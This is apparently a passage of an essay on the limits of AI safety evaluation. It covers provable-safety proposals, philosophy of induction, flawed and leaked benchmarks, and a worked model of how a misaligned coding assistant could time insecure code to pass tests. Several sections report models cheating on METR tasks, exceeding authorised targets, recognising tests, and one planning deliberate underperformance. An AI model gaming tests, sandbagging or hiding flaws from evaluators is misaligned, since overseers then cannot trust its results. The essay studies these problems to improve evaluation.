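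Dickson mainly objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

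Dickson also thinks the necessary models are far out of reach. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, scientists would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about the body's starting condition, but mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google's scientists years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He doubts that AI will close these gaps in time, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on them. Finally, buyers can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, and it is even harder to tell with a chatbot reached over the internet.

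Some defenders reply that Dickson attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made, because a machine can refuse listed sequences without simulating a human body. They are right about the synthesiser above. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against this system, which would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

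Martinez Suñe disputes Dickson's claim that advocates expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. He replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is a quantifiable limit on risk. His reply corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but a probability calculated from a bad model may still be badly wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it is not evidence that anyone can write an adequate one. They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because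 a verifier's model has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker's has to be right about only one.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow for a set of possible human actions and that the proof hold for each of them. The synthesiser meets this requirement easily because its program refuses a listed sequence whatever the customer does, but the requirement is much harder to meet for a chatbot. Hardly any useful answer is provably harmless if the model allows readers to do anything with it, and if the model allows only sensible reactions, the proof depends on an assumption about readers. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology, and nobody seems to have a good answer yet. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the model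 must include human psychology because AI can do unforeseen harm in the social world as well as the physical one.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring the system while it runs is a way to find out when it isn't. This answers an objection in another comment under the same post, that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee.

Much of this dispute is about the word "provable". In a related discussion of a post on self-driving cars, a critic who thinks nobody can prove safety in an open world suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is provable given certain assumptions. Researchers could measure progress by how far they reduce the assumptions. The post's writer liked the idea and retitled the post accordingly.

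### A safety bound for a disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical proof of safety for a system that does not yet exist. The system is a predictor that would answer questions with probabilities. Its training would push it towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities obtained by starting from initial beliefs and updating them on all the training data. The predictor is "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for what happens after people receive its answers.

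A guardrail checks each answer before release. The predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and the surrounding software withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm, so that the guardrail lets harmful answers through.

Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in *log-odds*, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. With a limit of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the odds could at most double, for example from about 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. The central theorem is

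probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

To define these two numbers, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the predictor's settings are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

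The proof is short. After any amount of training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> times its initial value, so it is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>. Since this limit holds in every band, it holds overall, however training distributes predictors among the bands. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C*<sub>bad</sub> were a billion, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed. These figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither *C*<sub>bad</sub> nor *R*<sub>shell</sub> can be computed directly in practice.

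They expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be small because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misses 100 critical messages for each of them. If each miss had a probability of 1 in 100 and the misses were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. The caution is necessary because one false belief, such as that a certain kind of encouragement is harmless, could cause all 10,000 misses at once, and the relevant probability might then be closer to 1 in 100.

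### Which assumptions people could check

Formally, the bound needs only a finite *C*<sub>bad</sub> that applies in every band throughout training, and a guarantee that training never reaches predictors that could not have arisen at the random start. Concluding that a deployed system is safe takes much more:

| Assumption | What a check could establish |
|---|---|
| Training never rewards the effects of answers | Reviewers can look for explicit rewards in the training procedure; a stricter mathematical version is hard to test from outside |
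| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Finding many in a narrow band would refute this, but finding none would not confirm it |
| Training does not favour dangerous predictors | Researchers can test whether the signals that steer training also pick out stand-ins for dangerous predictors |
| The predictor understands statements as people mean them | Tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions can reveal failures |
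| The Bayesian posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Someone has to check or assume this for each harm and each deployment, since many acceptable answers can add up to harm |
| The initial beliefs and the data are neutral, and the data reveal the relevant hazards | Reviewers can look for bias and gaps, but the theorem does not settle whether the data are sufficient |

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor becomes safe in the limit. This result needs fewer assumptions but doesn't show that a predictor is safe after any particular amount of training.

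Even if every assumption held, the result would not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or AI agents built on top of the predictor. It also doesn't apply to models trained by rewarding the effects of their outputs, because that violates the condition on training. To use the bound in a safety case, a developer would first have to build a different kind of system.

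### What a proof gains

For the synthesiser, the proof removes the need to assume that the control program will treat untested orders like the tested ones. The list still has to be complete. Tests on the real machine provide some evidence about its sensors and chips, which a proof about the program cannot provide, so a careful manufacturer would want both the proof and the tests.

Writing down the world model and specification also gives outsiders specific claims to dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with other safety-critical industries, where developers must state the premises behind their risk estimates and regulators can challenge them. But a model contains only what its builders thought to include. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, yet the proof cannot show that it does. If the model leaves out the possibility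 that a customer owns a second synthesiser with no list, a reviewer has to notice the omission.

A safety proof also assumes a tolerable level of risk, which people have to choose. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide it through collective deliberation, while Bengio and colleagues leave the limit on added risk to the designer. A verifier can then calculate whether the modelled system stays within the limit, but only observation can show whether the real system matches the model.

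## Why a test result depends on background assumptions

Observations of a real system also need assumptions before anyone can draw a conclusion from them. A hypothesis, H, rarely implies a test result by itself. It implies a prediction, E, only together with some background assumptions, A:

H and A → E.

If the predicted result E does not happen, then the hypothesis H, the background assumptions A, or both are false, but logic alone cannot settle which. If E does happen, it supports H only as far as A is credible, because nothing about the test follows from H alone.

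Both problems have affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, each drawn from a real report of a fault in public software. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix. Automatic tests, hidden from the model, then accept or reject the fix. Suppose H is "this model can fix this fault" and A is "the tests accept any correct fix". If the tests reject the model's fix, either the model failed or the tests are wrong.

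OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of the company's models did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 7 had other faults. In total, 82 problems were flawed, or 59.4 per cent of those audited. That rate does not apply to the full set because OpenAI selected problems its model often failed, but the 82 mean that at least 16.4 per cent of the full set is flawed. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

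The passes were doubtful too, because a pass supports the claim that a model can fix unfamiliar faults only if the fault was unfamiliar to it. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some problems, so it must have seen those in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes.

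Flawed tests make a model look weaker than it is, and leaked answers make it look stronger. Underestimating the model is more dangerous in an inability argument, where the developer offers the model's failures as evidence of safety.

### Duhem and Quine

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test one hypothesis in isolation, partly because reading an instrument already relies on theories about how it works. One of his examples was an 1850 experiment in which Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Physicists had predicted the opposite from Newton's theory that light consists of particles. In Duhem's view, the experiment showed that at least one of the assumptions behind that prediction was wrong, but it could not show that the claim that light consists of particles was the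 mistake. He thought physicists had to use "good sense" to decide which assumption to give up.

Two episodes from astronomy show how hard it can be to tell whether a failed prediction is due to the theory or to a background assumption. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, some astronomers searched for another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and this time Newton's theory was wrong. Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

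In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine defended a wider thesis than Duhem's, extending it from physics to all our beliefs, even mathematics and logic. He held that people can keep any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision. Quine later softened this, saying that experience usually tests a cluster of statements rather than the whole of science. Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1960 that logic does not guarantee that a suitable, nontrivial replacement for A always exists.

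An argument about certifying AI needs only Duhem's thesis, extended from physics to software. Under Quine's thesis, a company could keep claiming that its coding assistant is safe after any number of failed tests, by blaming the prompts, then the scorer, then the people who ran the tests. The company might avoid contradicting itself, but nobody else would have a reason to believe the claim.

### Norton's material theory of induction

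Even if holism is true, a single rule for drawing conclusions from evidence might work for every test. A universal criterion of safety might then still be possible. The philosopher John Norton denies that such a rule exists. Like Duhem and Quine, he writes about science in general, not AI.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, therefore all do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, therefore all do. Both have the form "Some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's", but the first is secure and the second is weak, because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures. Norton calls a fact that licenses such an inference a *material postulate*. He concludes that facts about a particular domain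 license inferences from evidence, and that the form of an inference is never enough on its own.

Norton argues that requiring the A's to be uniform would not repair the rule, because the world is uniform only in some respects. If the rule lists those respects, it becomes a set of facts about particular domains; otherwise, "uniform" just means "the kind of thing for which this rule works".

Norton finds the same difficulty with other rules. One such rule is to trust a hypothesis that has passed a *severe* test, meaning a test it would very probably have failed if it were false. This is good advice for safety testing, since a pass means little if an unsafe system would probably have passed too. But whether a test is severe depends on facts about the test and the thing tested. Norton's evidence is a survey of existing rules, so he makes it plausible that no universal rule works but does not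 prove it.

Testing one copy of an AI model is informative about the others because every copy has the same internal settings. It is much less clear which kinds of prompt are similar enough for a result on one to apply to another. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English might agree in another language or after a long conversation. Norton notes that before modern chemistry, it was hard to know which properties all samples of a substance would share. AI evaluators have much the same difficulty knowing which behaviors a model will show across prompts.

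### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who treats degrees of belief as probabilities, can answer that there is a universal rule after all, namely Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)].

Here P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the test. P(E | H) and P(E | not-H) are the *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. On this view, the same rule applies to bismuth and wax, and only these probabilities differ.

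The theorem even gives a kind of answer to Duhem's question about what to blame. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of the sound problems in SWE-bench Verified and none of the flawed ones. If a share *f* of the problems is flawed, the probability that a problem the model failed is a flawed one is

*f* / [*f* + 0.2 (1 − *f*)].

The answer is 36 per cent if *f* is 10 per cent, the top of Epoch AI's earlier range, and about 50 per cent if *f* is 16.4 per cent, the minimum implied by OpenAI's audit. The formula is the same in both cases, but engineers had to read the tests to find *f*.

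Norton makes the same complaint about the theorem in general. Whether a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white depends on how likely we were to see a white swan if some swans are not white, and we cannot get that number from the theorem. He also argues that probabilities do not suit every domain. For example, if hydrogen atoms appeared at random and uniformly throughout infinite space, we could not assign equal probabilities to equal volumes and have them add up to one.

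That second argument matters little for AI tests, which involve a limited number of tasks and outcomes. A single Bayesian rule for revising probabilities may well handle all of them, but it would not be a universal criterion of safety, because somebody still has to supply the priors and likelihoods for the system in question.

### Whether licensing facts need licences

If facts license inferences, people need to know those facts, and they usually learn them through further inferences, which need licensing facts of their own. John Worrall and Thomas Kelly both raised this objection in 2010. Kelly asks us to consider the moment just before anybody had learned anything by induction, when people knew only particular observations and nothing general enough to license a first inference beyond them. Gerhard Schurz argues that the licensing facts would have to become more general without end.

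Norton (2021), in *The Problem of Induction*, replies that the facts do not form a ladder. Scientists provisionally assume the fact they need, then must find support for it or give up the inference. In a mature science, the results come to support one another. Physicists came to accept the conservation of energy because separate experiments showed that it held for falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. Norton accepts that some of this support is circular, but thinks the circularity is harmless unless it leads to a contradiction or leaves the question undecided.

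This answer works well for thermodynamics but less well for AI evaluation, which has no comparable network of established results. Norton says that justification may be only partial in the early stages of a science. His account still suggests a sensible practice for evaluators, who could treat each unsupported assumption as something they must later justify, and withdraw the conclusion if they cannot.

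### From the test set to use

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, apply a similar argument to AI. Researchers usually train a model on one part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. To expect the same accuracy in use, people must infer that the new environment is like the test data. The standard theory assumes that all the data, including the inputs the model receives in use, come independently from a single probability distribution. Spelda and Stritecky object that this assumption is itself a prediction about unseen cases, so using it to justify such predictions is circular. The assumption is especially doubtful when adversaries choose inputs to cause mistakes.

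They turn instead to a proof by Schurz that needs no assumption about the world being uniform. Suppose *m* methods each make a prediction in every round, and we then learn how well each one did. Schurz's rule predicts a weighted average of their predictions, with much more weight on the methods that have done best so far. For a broad class of ways to score errors from 0 to 1, the rule's success rate after *n* rounds is behind that of the best method by at most

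1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*).

With ten methods, the gap is at most 27 percentage points after 100 rounds and 8.5 after 1,000.

Unlike the rules in Norton's survey, this one has a formal and universal guarantee, but only that we will do almost as well as the best method available. If all ten methods predict badly, the rule will too. The guarantee also depends on learning the true outcome after each round, and we can't observe hundreds of catastrophes to find out which safety test predicts them best.

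### Five assumptions behind a safety test

A safety test of an AI model usually needs at least these case-specific assumptions:

- The testers drew out the model's full capability.
- The test tasks resemble the tasks the model will do in use.
- The tested system is the one that people will use.
- The scorer is right about what counts as a pass.
- The model does not behave differently because somebody is testing it.

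How much each assumption matters depends on the claim. An inability argument relies heavily on the first, and an argument that the model is trustworthy relies heavily on the last.

A model's full capability is hard to draw out because it depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly after Epoch AI improved its harness, test environments and limits on text length in February 2026.

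Tests often don't closely resemble real use. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while people at work often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree about whether someone did it well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that topped Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the organisation's standard for employees.

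Testers sometimes deliberately test a different system from the public one. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute used a version without the public model's guardrails against cyberattacks. That version is the right one for testing what the model can do, but the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public model. The institute also described its results as a minimum, since the model could probably do more.

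Zero Energy also depended on the testers having set up the test as they intended, an assumption that is not on the list and turned out to be false. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's admission that it mistakenly gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had planned. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about attackers who still have to get into a network than about those already inside. The institute plans to test both starting points in the next version.

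Evaluators can sometimes make an assumption true. For example, Epoch AI deletes the later history of each software project before a model starts work on it and blocks internet access, so that the model cannot look up the human fix. These measures don't stop the model from using fixes it remembers from training.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's *50 per cent time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mainly on how METR scored the model's cheating.

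METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
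|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the last at nearly seven working weeks. The other two estimates lie outside the first confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation under a given scoring rule but not for doubt about the rule itself.

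Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated depends on a different assumption. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how often the model does the work properly. As a measure of what the model can do, it assumes that a model that cheated could not have solved the task honestly, when cheating may just have been easier. Counting cheating as success assumes that finding a loophole takes the same ability as doing the task. Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

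METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This reasoning is a fair example of Duhem's good sense, but it relies on new assumptions. OpenAI supplied the other scores, and its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not alter its conclusions.

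Even if the scorer is correct, the tasks may not resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: computers can score all the tasks automatically, none involve other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people, which is too strong, because some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, are also easy to score. But results on METR's tasks and on real work do differ widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, even the lowest estimate of the time horizon for a model released months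 earlier was 11.3 hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One new task was to design evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

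### When a model may recognise the test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, so its behaviour there may not carry over to use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI trained the newer model to respect limits, but the model could also have learned to recognise this sort of test. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI tested both models under the same conditions. Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. This does not show that awareness changed either model's behaviour, which researchers could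 establish only by comparing how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested and when it believes it is not.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably notice worse misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to evade monitoring. It thinks an ordinary evaluation before release cannot rule this out, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

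## How one set of test results supports different conclusions

People who agree on every test result can still disagree about what the results show, because their conclusions also depend on how they think an unsafe system would have behaved. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with the coding assistant, using deliberately simple mathematics. The company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks, and if all the code is secure, customers will use the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is aligned and always writes secure code, and a 50 per cent chance that it is misaligned and prefers to write code with security holes once customers are using it.

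The assistant passes every test. Since an aligned assistant was certain to pass and the odds started out even, Bayes' theorem gives

odds that the assistant is misaligned = *P* : 1,

where *P* is the probability that a misaligned assistant would pass all 1,000 tests. The test results do not contain *P*. The company has to assume something about how misaligned assistants behave, and Kovařík and colleagues work through several possibilities.

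### A fixed error rate

Suppose that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code on 1 per cent of tasks, at random, in tests and in use alike. It then passes with a probability of

0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.000043,

so the odds of misalignment fall from even to about 1 in 23,000. A misaligned assistant would give customers about 100 pieces of insecure code, but the company has good reason to think it doesn't have one.

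Much of that confidence depends on the assumed rate of 1 per cent, which nobody measured. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a misaligned assistant would pass the tests 37 per cent of the time, so after a pass the company should still put the chance that its assistant is misaligned at 27 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, that chance is nearly 48 per cent, and the results have barely changed the company's estimate. A misaligned assistant would also do less damage at these lower rates, producing about ten pieces of insecure code at 0.1 per cent and one at 0.01 per cent.

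### An assistant that recognises tests

Now suppose that a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real work. It writes secure code in every test and insecure code for every customer, so *P* is 1 and the chance of misalignment stays at 50 per cent. More tests of the same kind would not change this. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the tests would still show that the assistant can write secure code, which matters if the company is worried only about incompetence.

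Models have already reasoned this way. In a case that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would prevent its release. It noted that it was being tested for deployment readiness and planned to answer some questions incorrectly. It then suspected that the real test was whether it would cheat, and answered them correctly.

A system can behave this way without reasoning. In an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve, researchers wanted to keep replication rates low, so they checked the rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all others. Selection favoured whatever passed the check, and training an AI model against a recognisable test could have the same effect.

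### An assistant that cannot tell tests from use

The company might try to make its tests indistinguishable from real work. If it succeeded, a misaligned assistant would have to write insecure code at the same rate, *p*, in both. A higher rate would cause more damage after deployment but make deployment less likely. Kovařík and colleagues calculate the rate such an assistant would choose if it were as strategic as possible.

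Count each piece of insecure code in use as worth 1 to the assistant, each piece of secure code as worth *u*, and never reaching customers as worth 0. The expected value of a rate *p* is the chance of passing multiplied by the value of 10,000 uses:

(1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup> × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*] × 10,000.

Take the simplest case, in which writing secure code for customers is worth no more to the assistant than staying unreleased, so that *u* = 0. Apart from the constant factor, the slope of the expression is

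(1 − *p*)<sup>999</sup> × (1 − 1,001*p*),

which is zero at *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant therefore writes insecure code on about one task in a thousand. It passes with a probability of (1,000/1,001)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, and then produces about ten pieces of insecure code in 10,000 uses. After a clean run, the chance that the company has a misaligned assistant is 0.368/1.368, or 27 per cent.

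With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant's best rate of producing insecure code falls to 1/10,001, but its chance of passing is still about 37 per cent. A clean run therefore leaves the same 27 per cent chance of misalignment as before. The extra tests do help, because a misaligned assistant that passes now produces only about one piece of insecure code.

The general solution is

*p* = 1 − 1,000 / [1,001 × (1 − *u*)],

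or zero if this is negative, and it is extremely sensitive to *u*. Starting from *p* = 0, a small increase in *p* gains 1 − *u* per use for every unit of the increase but costs about 1,000*u* through the higher risk of failing. Writing insecure code is worthwhile only if 1 − *u* is greater than 1,000*u*, that is, if *u* is below 1/1,001. If secure code is worth more to the assistant than that, its best rate is zero. It passes every test and never harms a customer, although it is still misaligned. If *u* is slightly negative, at −0.001, the assistant doubles its rate to about 0.2 per cent and passes only 14 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how to measure an AI system's preferences to a thousandth of anything, so the company could not tell which of these cases it was in.

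### Partial recognition and missed harm

In practice, tests are probably neither perfectly disguised nor completely transparent. Kovařík and colleagues therefore consider an assistant that usually cannot tell whether it is being tested but occasionally sees something that could occur only in a test or only in real use. A misaligned assistant writes secure code when it sees proof of a test and insecure code when it sees proof of real use. When it sees neither, its behavior depends on how often each kind of proof appears.

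If real tasks often contain such proof, the assistant does best by waiting for it. It writes secure code whenever it is unsure, so it passes any number of tests, and then writes insecure code for customers whose tasks are provably real. If the tests contain no giveaways and *u* is 0, the formula above gives the same threshold as before, so waiting is best when at least one real task in 1,001 contains proof. If 1 per cent of real tasks contain it, customers would get about 100 pieces of insecure code. The assistant with a fixed error rate of 1 per cent would do the same damage, but the tests would almost certainly have caught that assistant.

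If most tests are recognisable as tests, a task with no such sign is probably real, and the assistant takes more risks with it. Suppose that 99 per cent of the company's 1,000 tests are recognisable and that no real task is recognisable as real. Only ten tests then look real, and the assistant does best by misbehaving on about 10 per cent of the tasks that have no sign either way. It still passes 37 per cent of the time, but it does about a hundred times as much damage as it would if every test were realistic. More tests help in this case, provided that some of them look real.

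The reasoning so far assumes that the company recognises insecure code when it sees it. Kovařík and colleagues drop that assumption by letting the assistant "pretend", which means doing whatever best serves its goals without any risk of detection. For example, it might write a flaw that the checking software cannot recognise. A misaligned assistant would then never write honestly secure code, because pretending is no riskier and gains it more. If an undetectable flaw is worth more than 1/1,001 as much to the assistant as an obvious one, it will pretend on every task, by the same calculation that made it harmless when *u* was high.

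Testers can also be wrong about aligned systems, which can make mistakes just as well-intentioned programmers do. If an aligned assistant accidentally wrote insecure code on one task in 1,001, it would pass no more often than the strategic one, and a clean run would leave the odds at 50:50.

The table shows what the same clean run implies in each case. An asterisk marks a figure that follows from Kovařík and colleagues' assumptions but does not appear in their paper. For the fixed error rate, the paper gives the odds only as less than 1 in 20,000.

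| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a clean run | Insecure outputs in 10,000 uses, if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random on 1 per cent of tasks | 1 in 23,000* | 1 in 23,000* | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100%* | 50%* | 10,000* |
| Cannot recognise tests; *u* = 0 | 37% | 27%* | 10 |
| Cannot recognise tests; *u* above 1/1,001 | 100%* | 50%* | 0* |
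| Sees proof of real use in 1 per cent of real tasks; tests have no giveaways | 100%* | 50%* | 100* |
| Writes flaws that testers cannot detect | 100%* | 50%* | 10,000, all hidden* |

The probability of misalignment is a poor guide to danger on its own, because a 50 per cent probability is compatible with anywhere from zero to 10,000 pieces of insecure code.

A company that did not know which row applied could average over them. Suppose it gave equal weight to the random, the test-recognising and the strategic assistant with *u* = 0. A clean run would then lower the chance of misalignment to 31 per cent. The test-recognising assistant, the worst kind, would account for 73 per cent of that remaining chance, up from a third before the run, because it never fails a test.

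Kovařík and colleagues offer these models as illustrations and warn against trusting results that hold in a model but not in reality. Someone who considered only perfectly disguised tests might conclude that enough testing can make the harm as small as we like, which is false if the assistant can recognise some real tasks or hide some flaws. They also argue against waiting for more evidence before worrying about strategic behaviour, because it may go unnoticed when it first appears and solutions may take time to develop.

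### No failures in *n* tests

Engineers often avoid priors altogether and use the zero-failure rule, also known as the rule of three. If a system fails with a fixed probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, it passes all of them with a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95 per cent confidence:

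*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

For the coding assistant, 1,000 tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3 per cent, or about 30 failures in 10,000 uses, at 95 per cent confidence. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. Concluding that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit would require a prior.

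Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, reverses this calculation to find how many tests are needed. Testers need 2,996 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a problem that occurs on one task in a thousand, and 4,606 for a 99 per cent chance.

Applying the rule to real use requires two premises beyond the usual assumptions behind a safety test. The test tasks must be a random sample of the tasks in use, and the trials must be independent. If the 1,000 tests were 100 tasks, each in ten near-identical versions, and the assistant always passed or failed all ten together, *n* would be 100 and the limit would be 3 per cent. An assistant that recognises tests could fail every real task without contradicting the rule, because the rule limits only the failure rate under test conditions.

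Even when every premise holds, the rule shows that testing gives little evidence about very rare failures. Software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Regulators wanted some flight-control software to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if we know nothing about a system in advance and it then runs for a time *t* without failing, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of running for another *t* without failing. By the same reasoning, after 1,000 tests without a failure, the coding assistant would have only a 9 per cent chance of getting through its next 10,000 uses without one.

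A disaster-free operating record cannot realistically show that the risk of catastrophe is low enough. If the tolerable chance of a disaster is one in ten million per year, as in the illustrative safety case, showing that a system meets it would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Developers therefore have to rely on something else, such as an inability argument, which holds that the system is not capable of causing a disaster.

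### Limits of black-box testing

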